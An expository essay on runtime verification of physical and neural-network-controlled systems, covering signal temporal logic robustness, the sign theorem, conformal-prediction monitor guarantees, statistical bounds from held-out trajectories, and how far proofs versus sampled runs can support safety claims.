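# Testing runtime verification guarantees on held-out trajectories

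## Specifications, robustness, monitors and held-out trajectories

Runtime verification checks a system against a formal specification while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads the system's states or sensor readings as they arrive and reports whether the run satisfies the specification, violates it, or could still do either. Engineers use monitors on aircraft, cars, robots and other machines whose software acts on the physical world, including machines that steer by neural networks. Many published monitors come with a theorem that if the monitor reports that a run satisfies the specification, it does, either without exception or with a stated probability. Researchers usually then test the finished monitor on recorded runs that weren't used to build it, and report how often the theorem's conclusion held. Views differ on what such a test can establish.

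Classical verification aims to prove that every possible behaviour of a system is correct, which requires a mathematical model of the system. A monitor checks only one behaviour at a time, so it needs no model, as Maler points out in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*. It works on any black box that produces recordings, whether a simulator or a real machine. But it doesn't show whether the recorded behaviours cover what the system can do, which is a separate problem.

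### Trajectories and specifications

A trajectory, or trace, is the recorded sequence of a system's states or observations over one run. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025), a paper on monitors that keep the monitored data private, defines it as a finite sequence of samples and their sampling times. For example, an altimeter log with one reading per second is a trajectory.

A specification is a formal statement of what a trajectory must do. The usual language for physical systems is signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced. Its smallest statements are numerical comparisons, such as "altitude is at least 750 metres", which are true or false at each moment. "Not", "and" and "or" combine them. Temporal operators then stretch a statement over time, and each carries a time bound: "always between 0 and 4 seconds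 from now" requires the statement to hold at every moment of that window, and "eventually between 0 and 4 seconds from now" requires it to hold at one moment at least. (A further operator, "until", requires one statement to hold up to the moment at which another becomes true.)

Nesting these operators produces the kind of requirements that engineers write in prose. In an example from Maler and Ničković, a signal's absolute value must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger switches on, that value must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. When every window in a formula is bounded, a finite recording is enough to decide whether the formula holds.

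### Robustness and the sign theorem

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a signal came to meeting or violating a requirement. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate this with two signals that both meet the requirement "after a drop below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". The first meets it comfortably, but the second barely does, and a little bounded noise is enough to make the second violate it. They therefore compute a number, the robustness, instead of a truth value. Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, credit them, along with Donzé and Maler, with the modern form of the idea.

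Robustness is defined recursively, with the robustness of a formula computed from that of its subformulas. The notation ρ(φ, t) means the robustness of formula φ at time t on a given trajectory.

- For a comparison "f ≥ 0", ρ is the value of f at time t. For "altitude is at least 750", f is the altitude minus 750.
- For "not φ", ρ is −ρ(φ, t).
- For "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of the two values; for "φ or ψ", the larger.
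- For "always φ between a and b", ρ is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ from t + a to t + b.
- For "eventually φ between a and b", ρ is the maximum over the same times.

"Always" uses the minimum because the worst moment determines how securely a requirement on every moment holds, while "eventually" uses the maximum because one good moment is enough.

Suppose an aircraft must stay at or above 750 metres over five samples, one second apart, and the logged altitudes are 812, 790, 764, 771 and 803. The margins over 750 are 62, 40, 14, 21 and 53. Because the specification is "always between 0 and 4 seconds, altitude is at least 750", its robustness is the smallest margin, 14 metres. If the third reading had been 745, its margin, and therefore the robustness, would have been −5 metres.

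The same log shows how nesting works. Suppose a recovery rule requires that, at each of the first three samples, if the altitude is below 780 metres, it reaches 800 within two seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the value at each sample is the larger of the altitude minus 780 and the highest reading in the two-second window minus 800. At the first sample these are 32 and 12, which gives 32. At the second they are 10 and −10, which gives 10. At the third they are −16 and 3, which gives 3. The 3 comes from the last reading, 803, which falls within the window. The minimum over the three samples is 3, so the aircraft meets the rule by 3 metres.

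What links the number to the truth value is a result that one may call the sign theorem. Fainekos and Pappas proved it for metric temporal logic, the timed logic that STL extends with numerical comparisons, and it carries over to STL:

*If the robustness of a trajectory is positive, the trajectory satisfies the specification. If the robustness is negative, the trajectory violates it.*

A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether the specification holds. Some papers, including *Geometric Controller Synthesis for Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic* (Malik, 2026), nonetheless state the theorem as "robustness is at least zero if and only if the specification holds". That version fails when specifications can be negated. At an altitude of exactly 750 metres, both "altitude is at least 750" and "not (altitude is at least 750)" have robustness zero, but only the first is true.

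Fainekos and Pappas also proved a stronger result than the sign theorem. If another trajectory differs from the original at every sample by less than the absolute value of the original's robustness, it has the same truth value. In the altitude example, any log that differs from the original by less than 14 metres at every reading also satisfies the specification. For some formulas, the computed robustness errs on the cautious side by understating this tolerance. In their example, a signal stays at 0 under the rule "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The signal could move by almost 2 without breaking the rule, but the recursion returns 1.

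The word for what the sign theorem provides is soundness: whenever the robustness or the monitor's verdict indicates satisfaction, the specification is in fact satisfied. But the theorem concerns a single trajectory, complete and exactly known. It has no bearing on the next flight, or on the second half of the current one. (Even on a complete log it can mislead if the recording or the computation departs from the theorem's premises.)

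### What a running monitor lacks

An offline monitor works after the fact from a saved log and can apply the recursion directly. An online monitor, such as one on board an aircraft, has only the part of the trajectory that has already happened.

One response is to replace the single robustness value with an interval that covers every possible continuation of the run, as *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) does. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest robustness that any continuation could produce, and the algorithm computes it by filling in future samples with the lowest and highest values the signal can take. Suppose the aircraft's altitude must lie between 0 and 15,000 metres, and the monitor has seen 812, 790 and 764. The robustness is −750 in the worst continuation, where the aircraft hits the ground, and 14 in the best,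 where the remaining readings are high enough not to lower the minimum. The interval from −750 to 14 contains both negative and positive values, so the verdict is "unknown". *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes the same three verdicts, true, false and unknown, for online monitors in general.

Such a monitor is sound for every continuation. Deshmukh and colleagues used theirs to stop simulations as soon as the verdict was certain, which saved 10 to 20 percent of simulation time in most experiments. However, it gives little early warning. For an "always" specification, it can report a violation once one has occurred, but if low altitudes remain physically possible, it cannot report satisfaction until the window has closed. In the example, it stays at "unknown" through the fourth reading, whether the aircraft is levelling off or diving.

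To conclude more than this, a monitor has to predict the rest of the trajectory. The main example in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) is a simulated F-16 fighter performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The specification requires its altitude to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, which is two seconds. A recurrent neural network forecasts the remaining altitudes from those observed so far, and the monitor computes the robustness of the forecast. The sign theorem then applies only to the forecast, so a robustness of 14 does not prove that the actual flight will satisfy the specification. The aircraft could fly 30 metres lower than forecast and violate it.

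The past is also uncertain, because a monitor has only sensor readings, not the state itself. If the altimeter is never wrong by more than 10 metres, the tolerance result implies that a trajectory with a measured robustness of 14 truly satisfies the specification, with at least 4 metres to spare. If the altimeter can be wrong by 20 metres, the true trajectory could still violate the specification at the same measured robustness. The guarantee on the true trajectory therefore holds only if the sensor error stays within the assumed bound, and someone has to supply that bound.

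Maler is sceptical that all these bounds can be derived from equations for physical systems in general, because software has faithful models all the way down to the transistors, whereas models of physical things are useful approximations, and complete lists of requirements hardly exist either. Learned components make the derivation harder. In their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe neural networks for perception and control as fragile, which they attribute to how the networks learn and to differences between the training data and the conditions of use. No short equation describes what a neural network flying the aircraft will do next, but engineers do have recordings of its past behaviour.

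### Three kinds of guarantee

Theorems about monitors come in three forms, and it is not always obvious which one a paper uses. Let C be a monitor's margin for its own prediction error. The monitor clears a run, meaning it declares that the run satisfies the specification, only when the predicted robustness exceeds C. The error on a run is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness, so a large positive error means the prediction was too optimistic.

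Under a *universal* guarantee, the error never exceeds C on any trajectory that meets the theorem's assumptions. The sign theorem and the interval method above give guarantees of this form. Such a guarantee involves no probability, and one counterexample refutes it.

A *marginal* guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ on average:

$$P_{D,X}\big(\text{error on } X \le C(D)\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

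Here X is a new trajectory and D is the calibration set, the earlier trajectories from which the monitor's designers computed C. The probability is taken over the random draw of both X and D. Lindemann and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for their F-16 monitor, with δ = 0.05. They use conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on past runs to set a margin for the next one. They note that the guarantee does not hold conditionally on the particular calibration set used.

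A *calibration-conditional* guarantee puts the two draws in separate places:

$$P_{D}\Big(P_{X}\big(\text{error on } X \le C(D)\big) \ge 1-\delta\Big) \ge 1-\beta .$$

With confidence 1 − β over the data drawn, the designers' margin covers the error on at least a fraction 1 − δ of new trajectories.

Suppose a thousand laboratories each draw their own calibration set and use the same method to build a monitor from it, with δ = 0.05. The monitors will differ in coverage, the share of new trajectories on which the error stays within the monitor's margin. A marginal guarantee only requires coverage to average at least 95 percent over laboratories, so half the monitors could have 93 percent and the other half 97. Under a calibration-conditional guarantee with β = 0.01, about 990 or more of the thousand monitors would each have at least 95 percent coverage. A buyer who receives only one monitor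 would prefer the calibration-conditional guarantee, but it requires a wider margin C.

Neither form guarantees the outcome of one particular flight. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues stress that the marginal form holds on average over runs, not for an individual run of a robot. Both forms also assume that the new trajectory comes from the same source as the calibration set. Independent draws from one distribution meet this assumption, as do exchangeable draws, whose joint probability stays the same when they are reordered.

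### Training, calibration and held-out trajectories

Designers who build a monitor from data divide their recorded trajectories into three parts. The F-16 study of Lindemann and colleagues used 1,520 trajectories for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. A second study, on a simulated self-driving car, used fewer trajectories (700, 200 and 100) because the simulator ran in real time and data came slowly.

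The designers use the training set to train the neural network to forecast. Training reduces the network's errors on those trajectories, so those errors do not show how large its errors will be on new ones. The designers therefore measure its errors on the calibration set and use them to set C.

Once they have done so, the calibration set can't serve as a test either. For the F-16 monitor, the method sets C to the 5,397th smallest of the 5,680 calibration errors, so 95 percent of those errors lie within C however good or bad the forecasts are. Checking the guarantee requires held-out trajectories, which influenced neither the forecasts nor the margin.

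Each held-out trajectory is a complete recording, so the tester can play the first part to the monitor, note the verdict, and then compute the true robustness offline from the whole recording. A missed violation is a run that the monitor cleared but that violates the specification, and a false alarm is a run that it flagged but that satisfies the specification. The tester can also count how often the error exceeded C. This can happen even when the verdict is correct, because a forecast can be far too optimistic about a flight that was never in danger. The empirical coverage is the share of held-out runs on which the error stayed within C.

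### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose the tester has fixed in advance which of these events counts as a failure, and N independent held-out runs produce none. The true failure probability p could still be above zero, so the tester needs to know how large it could be.

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all N runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. A large p makes a clean record unlikely. The tester rules out every p under which a clean record would have had a chance below 5 percent. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives

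$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

For N = 100 this is 2.95 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large N the bound is close to 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. This approximation is conservative. For N = 10 it gives 30 percent, while the exact value is 25.9 percent.

The argument extends to k failures. The tester now rules out every p under which k failures or fewer would have had a chance below 5 percent, so the bound solves

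$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{N-j} = 0.05 .$$

Each term on the left is the probability of exactly j failures, which is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail times the probability of any one such pattern. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^N remains. Solving for p gives the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which statistical software computes as the 95 percent quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. For a test of 100 runs, the bound is as follows.

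| Failures in 100 runs | Observed failure rate | Upper bound on the true rate (one-sided, 95 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 1 | 1 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 4 | 4 percent | 8.9 percent |
| 5 | 5 percent | 10.2 percent |

In the last row, a monitor with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 5 percent fails in 5 of 100 test runs. This result fits the guarantee, but it is also compatible with a true failure rate of 10 percent.

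GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use this bound for acceptance tests of control policies that a vendor delivers as a black box. The customer sets the highest failure probability it will tolerate, for instance 5 percent, and accepts the policy only if the upper bound is no higher. At 95 percent confidence, a policy tested on 100 runs can fail once and still pass, but two failures raise the bound to 6.2 percent. They prefer the exact bound to the textbook one based on the normal distribution, which becomes unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. With no failures, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the policy is certain never to fail.

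The 95 percent describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. If many testers each ran such a test, at least 95 percent of their bounds would lie at or above the true failure probability, for any N and any p. This holds only if the runs are independent and share one failure probability. GS and colleagues meet this requirement by resetting the simulator before every episode and drawing new starting conditions and new noise. A hundred excerpts from three long flights would not meet it. The monitor must also be finished before the test begins, because adjusting the margin after seeing the failures turns the held-out set into a second calibration set.

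The calculation does not depend on how the monitor works or which theorem accompanies it. Opinions differ on what the resulting number adds to the theorem. One view is that the proof provides the guarantee, and trajectories test whether the proof's premises hold in the system at hand. Another is that sampled trajectories can provide the guarantee themselves, with a stated probability and without a model of the system. A third is that randomly drawn trajectories reveal little about rare failures, even when those failures matter most.

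## The view that proof carries the guarantee and trajectories test its premises

The main argument for proof is that passing tests can't make a universal theorem more certain. Suppose a tester computes the robustness of 1,000 recorded flights, checks separately whether each flight met its specification, and finds that no flight with positive robustness violated it. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the rate of exceptions, but the proof of the sign theorem had already shown that the rate is zero, so the flights added no certainty.

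A theorem has the form "if these premises hold, then this conclusion follows", so when a run violates the conclusion, either a premise was false on that run, the program doesn't compute the quantity in the theorem, or the proof contains a mistake. On this view, trajectories are useful for finding these faults, and a tester should pick runs where a premise is likely to fail instead of drawing them at random.

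The argument is simplest for universal guarantees. If the guarantee is instead 95 percent coverage, a few misses are expected, and only an excess of misses is evidence against the premises. The tester then needs the statistics from the previous section to judge whether there are too many.

### Why the sign theorem holds

The proof uses induction on the structure of the formula to show that a formula with positive robustness is true and a formula with negative robustness is false. It first establishes both results for single comparisons. It then shows, for every operator, that if both results hold for the parts of a formula, they also hold for the whole.

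- For a comparison "f ≥ 0", the robustness is f itself, so both halves are immediate.
- For "not φ", positive robustness means that ρ(φ) is negative. By the second half, φ is false, so "not φ" is true. The case of negative robustness uses the first half in the same way.
- For "φ and ψ", the robustness is the smaller of two numbers. If it is positive, both numbers are positive and both parts are true. If it is negative, at least one number is negative, so that part is false and the whole is false with it.
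- For "φ or ψ", the same argument works with the larger number.
- "Always" is an "and" over all the moments in a window, and "eventually" is an "or" over them, so nothing new is needed.

The proof has to carry both halves because negation turns each into the other. The version that counts zero robustness as satisfaction fails at the negation step, where Malik's proof goes from "ρ(φ) is zero or less" to "φ is false". Someone who reads the proof line by line will find this error, but a test on random trajectories would almost certainly miss it, because a continuous quantity is hardly ever exactly zero (though a log rounded to whole metres might occasionally produce a zero).

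The correct theorem has only three premises: the program takes exact minima and maxima, the trajectory includes every moment the formula refers to, and the recorded values are the true ones. In practice, engineers depart from all three.

### Smoothed robustness can change sign

Many engineers compute robustness in order to improve a controller, not to judge one. An optimiser that adjusts the controller in small steps has to know how the robustness responds to a change at each sample. The exact maximum responds only to the largest sample and ignores the other ninety-nine. Engineers therefore often replace it with a smooth function, the log-sum-exp:

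$$\operatorname{smax}(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\kappa x_i}.$$

The sharpness κ sets how closely the function follows the true maximum M. The sum is at least its largest term, e^{κM}, and at most N times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by κ gives

$$M\;\le\;\operatorname{smax}(x_1,\dots,x_N)\;\le\;M+\frac{\ln N}{\kappa}.$$

Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) state these bounds in terms of a temperature τ = 1/κ in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, a toolbox for robot tasks that involve the shapes and positions of objects.

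The upper bound allows the smoothed robustness to have the wrong sign. Suppose a robot has 100 time steps to reach a goal, so the specification is "eventually, the robot is in the goal region". If it stays 0.3 metres short throughout, its robustness is −0.3 at every step, and the exact robustness of the specification is also −0.3, which is a violation. With κ = 10, the smoothed value is −0.3 + ln(100)/10, or about +0.16, so a monitor that checks the sign of this value would accept the run.

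A stalled robot is the worst case because all hundred terms are equally large and add to the sum. If the robot had come within 0.3 metres at one step and stayed at least 1.3 metres away at the others, the smoothed value would be −0.2995 or lower, with the correct sign. The smooth minimum, −smax(−x₁, …, −x_N), has the opposite bias. It never exceeds the true minimum, so "always" formulas come out too low and produce false alarms, while the error on "eventually" formulas produces missed violations.

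Luo and colleagues prove that some of their smoothed quantities never overstate the truth, including "left of", which compares the extreme points of two objects. For others, such as "close to" and "enclosed in", they prove only that the overstatement is at most some δ, which shrinks as τ does. A user can then subtract δ and trust the sign of the result. But the theorem covers only spatial relations at one moment. Their own test task also requires the robot to enter a goal region eventually, and smoothing that "eventually" over the time steps adds another error of up to τ times the logarithm of the number of steps. At their usual setting of τ = 0.01, this error is at most 0.046 for 100 steps, a tenth of the figure in the example above.

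One fix is to subtract the largest possible error in advance. Malik does this for "or", where two terms can add an error of at most ln(2)/κ. For the hundred steps above, the correction is 0.46, and the stalled robot gets −0.3 again. But a robot that enters the goal region by 0.3 metres at a single step, and is far away otherwise, now scores −0.16 and fails.

The correction also fails under negation. Malik's rule for "not" flips the sign of the smoothed value, which turns an underestimate into an overestimate. If A and B each have robustness 0.1, both are true, so "not (A and B)" is false, with exact robustness −0.1. With κ = 3, the sharpness in his case study, the smooth minimum of 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.1 − ln(2)/3, about −0.13. Flipping the sign gives +0.13, so the false formula passes as true. Rewriting the formula so that "not" applies only to single comparisons avoids the problem, and Luo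 and colleagues assume this form.

Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, take a different route and build smooth operators that keep the sign exactly. (Their system turns videos of a task into STL formulas and rewards a robot for satisfying them.) The operators are weighted averages. For the maximum, larger values get larger weights, and the rule depends on the sign of the true maximum:

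- if it is positive, average only the positive values;
- if it is negative, average all the values, which are then all negative;
- if it is zero, return zero.

The minimum works the same way with the signs reversed. An average of negative numbers is negative, so the stalled robot scores −0.3 at any sharpness. Nesting also preserves the sign, because the sign of a minimum or maximum depends only on the signs of its inputs. The induction for the sign theorem therefore still works without changes.

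However, the size of the smoothed value no longer shows how large a disturbance the run can tolerate, so the tolerance result of Fainekos and Pappas doesn't apply to it. For margins of 0.1 and 0.5 and a sharpness of 1, the sign-preserving minimum is 0.26. The run satisfies the specification, but a disturbance of 0.2 could make it violate the specification. The function also jumps at the boundary. As the smaller margin falls to zero with the other fixed at 0.5, the value approaches 0.19 and then drops to 0. The simplest remedy is probably to optimise with whatever smooth function works best and recompute the exact robustness for the verdict.

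Held-out runs would have revealed the fault in the log-sum-exp only if some of them violated the specification by less than 0.46 and also spent many steps near their best value. If 2 percent of runs fall in that band, a test of 100 runs misses the band with probability 0.98^100, or 13 percent, and even a run inside the band may not flip. One artificial trajectory with the value −0.3 at every step exposes the fault.

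The choice of held-out runs can make some faults impossible to find. Atasever and colleagues set the thresholds in their formulas on 70 percent of a collection of successful robot trajectories and check each formula on the other 30 percent. They keep a formula if its robustness is non-negative on roughly nine in ten of those runs, and for a task of pushing a cube all seven formulas passed. This is a sensible check that the formulas aren't too strict, but because every run is a success, it can't show that a formula is too lax or that smoothing has turned a failure into a pass. In another task the robot had to stand a tall peg upright and let go. The fitted threshold counted the peg as upright at up to 15.9 degrees of tilt, although it tips over at 11.8, and no theorem about robustness can correct a formula that accepts a falling peg. The trained robot got the peg upright at some point in 59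 percent of episodes and still had it standing at the end in 5 percent.

### What happens between samples

A recording gives the state only at separate moments, and a collision can happen between them. To cover the time between samples, the proof needs a bound on how fast the signal can change.

Suppose the distance f between a robot and an obstacle changes by at most L metres per second, which makes f Lipschitz with constant L. If samples are Δ seconds apart, every moment between them is within Δ/2 seconds of a sample, so f differs from its value at that sample by at most LΔ/2. For L = 2 and Δ = 0.1, the difference is at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 metres. If every sampled distance exceeds 0.1 metres, the robot did not hit the obstacle between samples either.

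A sharper version uses both neighbours. Between consecutive samples with values a and b, the lowest point the signal can reach is where a fall from a at full speed meets a climb to b at full speed. The value there is

$$\frac{a+b-L\Delta}{2}.$$

Distances of 0.12 and 0.09 metres give 0.005, so the robot stayed clear even though one sample was below 0.1. Distances of 0.12 and 0.05 give −0.015, so the robot may have touched the obstacle.

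In the previous section's altitude log, the guarantee depends on L, the limit on vertical speed. With the floor at 750 metres, the critical gap is between the readings of 764 and 771, one second apart. The formula gives a lowest possible altitude there of (1,535 − L)/2, which is at least 750 only if the aircraft never climbs or descends faster than 35 metres per second. The log contains a climb of 32 metres in one second. So the claim that this flight stayed above the floor throughout, and not just at the five instants it was recorded, depends on a speed limit that isn't in the log.

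An "eventually" requirement is easier to check, since one sample in the window that meets the condition is enough to satisfy it. Nested formulas need more care because the inner window also slides between samples.

Held-out trajectories are a poor test here if the same logger recorded them at the same rate, because they have the same gaps. The tester needs either to record a few runs at a much higher rate or to check the speed limit directly against what the motors can do.

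### From the model to the real system

A monitor that issues verdicts about a system's future behavior needs a model of how the system changes over time. A proof about the model applies to the real system only if the model matches it, and this premise is the most likely to fail.

Mitsch and Platzer (2014), in *ModelPlex*, made the premise checkable by computer during the run. The engineer first proves that a model of the controller and its physical surroundings is safe. From the model, ModelPlex then derives the condition that some step of the model leads from one state to the next. The derivation is itself a formal proof, so nobody has to trust a hand-written check. A monitor evaluates the condition in every control cycle. As long as the condition holds, the real run coincides with a run of the model, so the safety proof covers it. When the condition fails, a fallback controller takes over.

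In an invented example, the specification requires an aircraft to stay at or above 750 metres. In the model, the controller commands a descent rate d for at most one second at a time, and the actual rate differs from d by at most 5 metres per second. The controller may choose d only if d + 5 is no larger than the aircraft's height above 750 metres. The model is therefore safe, because the aircraft can't lose more height in one second than it has to spare. Suppose the aircraft is at 850 metres and the controller commands a descent of 40 metres per second. After one second, the model allows altitudes from 805 to 815 metres. If the altimeter reads 795, perhaps because of a downdraft, the monitor raises an alarm because the model doesn't allow that altitude, even though the aircraft is still 45 metres above the limit and meets the specification.

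This check is applied to a step only after the aircraft has taken it, which would be too late if a downdraft pushed the aircraft through the floor within one second. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also derive a check that is applied to each command before the controller carries it out, and a version that allows for disturbances up to a stated size, which is again a premise.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) applies a similar idea to sequences of events. Its example is a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store and must return to the entrance and abort if it measures high radiation. A model lists which events may follow which. One component checks each event against the model, and another works out what every continuation allowed by the model has in common. Once the rover has measured high radiation, every continuation ends in an abort, so the monitor can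 declare the mission incomplete two events before the abort. If the rover instead drives on to the next waypoint, the monitor returns a separate verdict, "rejected". This verdict means that the rover's behaviour no longer fits the model, so the monitor can't use the model to predict what follows. It doesn't mean that the rover has violated the specification.

It is sensible to distinguish a failure of the specification from a case where the theorem no longer applies, and doing so takes little computing time. In the stress tests of Ferrando and colleagues, checking an event against a model with 200 states took less than a millisecond, while prediction took about 700 milliseconds per event. The predictions are still conditional, because a verdict that the mission will certainly abort is correct only if the rover continues to behave as the model describes after the monitor issues the verdict.

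Nobody can write down the model of a system that steers by camera, because no equation gives the image the camera will record in a given state. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the camera with a neural network trained to produce the image from the state. They then compute, step by step, a region containing every trajectory the substitute system can follow from a given set of starting states. If the whole region satisfies the specification, so does each of those trajectories.

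That proof is about the substitute, and Geng and colleagues state plainly that their certificates don't hold for the real system. What connects the two is a set of measurements. On held-out images they compare the generated picture with the real one, and the controller's action on the one with its action on the other. From 20 starting states they also compare whole trajectories. The average deviation was between 0.07 and 0.8 percent of the range of the state variables in three standard control problems, and 4.45 percent in a braking task from a driving simulator. (In the braking task the "real" image at each step was the stored image with the nearest distance, so the comparison isn't quite with a live camera.)

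Their results also show that judging networks by image error alone can favor the wrong one. In one problem, in which a car must climb out of a valley, a network trained only to reproduce images had a slightly lower image error than one also trained to preserve the controller's actions, 0.0023 against 0.0029. Yet its trajectories deviated by 3.05 percent, against 0.07 percent for the other network.

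Carrying a certificate over to the real system requires a bound ε on the deviation at every step. If the certified robustness exceeds ε, the tolerance result of Fainekos and Pappas extends the certificate to the real system. An average over 20 runs doesn't supply such a bound. Even if all 20 runs, from independently drawn starting states, had stayed within a limit fixed in advance, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at most 14 percent of starting states exceed it. Geng and colleagues leave a statistical bound on the deviation to future work.

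*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) proves a result about the original system. Its largest example is a robot that navigates around obstacles, with a state of 26 numbers made up of its position and 24 distance readings. A neural network compresses these to two numbers. Different states can compress to the same point and then move to different points, so the method learns a set of possible next points instead of a single one. It divides the compressed space into cells and records a transition between two cells whenever the learned sets, widened by an error bound, allow it. If every path from a cell reaches the goal and avoids the obstacles, every original state that the network maps into that cell does so too, with at least 99.99 percent confidence.

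The error bound comes from Gaussian process regression, a method that returns a prediction μ(x) together with an uncertainty σ(x). In its simplest form the bound is

$$|\mu(x)-g(x)|\le B\,\sigma(x),$$

where g is the true function and B limits how irregular g can be. Suppose σ is 0.01 and the engineer takes B to be 5. The error is then at most 0.05, and the proof can rule out a cell that lies 0.1 away. If the true B is 20, the error can reach 0.2 and the robot may enter that cell after all. The 99.99 percent doesn't cover this mistake. It refers to a different step, in which the method maps obstacles and goals into the compressed space by sampling.

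The robot example fits the assumption about g poorly. A distance reading jumps when the beam passes the edge of an obstacle, but the bound assumes smooth functions, which have no jumps. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a smooth function with an additional hidden input can cover both sides of a jump, although this leaves more cells undecided. They certify about 48 percent of the compressed space. Their argument is plausible, but held-out data could test it directly, because a single new transition outside its predicted set would refute the bound.

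In a smaller example with six state variables, only about 40 percent of the sample trajectories that started in cells labelled as unable to satisfy the specification hit the obstacle. The rest reached the goal safely. The theorem covers only the cells labelled as satisfying, so this result doesn't contradict it. The method enlarges obstacles when it compresses them, so its negative labels are conservative and can be wrong.

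### Errors in the monitor's code

Even if every premise holds, the program may not do what the theorem describes. For example, an off-by-one index at the end of a window can drop the only sample that violates the specification.

Programmers often look for such errors by running two independent implementations on the same inputs and examining every disagreement. Luo and colleagues did this for their smoothed geometry on random pairs of polygons, and its distances and overlaps agreed well with those from Shapely, an established geometry library. However, this method can miss a mistake that both programs share, and a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong.

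A formally verified monitor removes much of that doubt. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), Schneider, Basin and colleagues describe VeriMon, a monitor they wrote in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that VeriMon's verdicts match the definition of its specification language, which describes timed events that carry data, and extracted a working program from the proof. They used that program as a test oracle, a source of correct answers, for two existing monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, and found discrepancies in the outputs of both.

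This is probably the best example in support of the view that proof carries the guarantee. The tests were valuable because one side of the comparison was backed by a proof. The inputs could also be artificial, since a coding error doesn't depend on whether a trajectory resembles real use. The proof still doesn't cover some of the code, such as the parts that read the specification and the log.

### When no usable model exists

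An obvious objection is that this view assumes too much. Verification requires a faithful model, complete requirements and a system small enough to verify, and Maler finds the first two lacking for most physical systems. He imagines a true believer who sets up a monitor to watch for violations, then adds that it will never go off because the system has been verified. The limit on size also matters in practice. In the braking task, Geng and colleagues could not decide 56 percent of the starting states within their 800-second time limit, even with their best method and a substitute for the camera.

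Defenders of proof can answer that many useful theorems need no faithful model. The sign theorem needs no model, and the sampling margin needs only a top speed. ModelPlex needs a model broad enough to include the system's actual behavior, but the model can be crude as long as a runtime check reports when the system departs from it. A monitor can also keep testing a premise statistically while the system is in service. If a camera supplies the altitude, the accuracy of the image reader becomes another premise, but an explicit one that someone can test.

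This answer works well for a controller with a simple safety envelope, such as a minimum height or a maximum speed. It works less well for a monitor that has to forecast what a neural network will do over the next two seconds, because in practice the deviation ε and the constant B are estimated from recorded runs. The trajectories then supply values used in the proof as well as testing its premises, and the guarantee can be no more certain than those estimates.

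## The view that sampled trajectories can supply the guarantee

Recorded runs already supply some of the constants in proofs about neural networks, and some researchers think they could supply the whole guarantee. These researchers start from the case where independent runs are the only evidence available. For example, someone certifying a learned controller that steers through traffic by camera has to treat the system as a black box that produces trajectories. Statistics can turn a finite number of these runs into a guarantee with a stated probability, whatever equations the system obeys.

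Lindemann and colleagues also note in the survey that checking a property of a single neural network over all its inputs is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Faster methods overestimate the set of outputs a network can produce, so they often fail to verify a correct network. These errors compound when an autonomous system runs such networks in a loop. Lindemann and colleagues give up soundness for what they call probabilistic soundness, where a positive verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

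### Testing the system before deployment

Statistical model checking, the older form of this idea, evaluates a system before deployment. In *Probabilistic verification of discrete event systems using acceptance sampling*, Younes and Simmons (2002) proposed simulating a system repeatedly, checking each run against the specification and applying a hypothesis test to the results. The user sets two bounds on the probability of a wrong answer. The alternative at the time was to use a model to compute numerically the probability that a run satisfies the specification. Younes and Simmons explain in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* that numerical methods scale poorly with the size of the model and work only for restricted classes of system.

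Let p be the probability that a run satisfies the specification, and suppose the engineer wants to know whether p is at least some threshold θ. No finite sample can separate a p just above θ from one just below it, so the test leaves a gap of half-width γ on either side. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) sets out the two hypotheses:

$$H_0: p \ge \theta+\gamma \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: p \le \theta-\gamma .$$

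The test has strength (α, β) if the probability of rejecting a system that meets H₀ is at most α and the probability of accepting one that meets H₁ is at most β.

With θ = 0.97 and γ = 0.02, a good system satisfies the specification in at least 99 percent of runs and a bad one in at most 95 percent. To limit both error probabilities to 5 percent, a suitable plan is to simulate 181 runs and accept the system if at most 4 violate the specification. By the binomial formula, a bad system then has at most a 4.9 percent chance of passing, and a good system has at most a 3.6 percent chance of failing. The test may return either verdict for a system in between.

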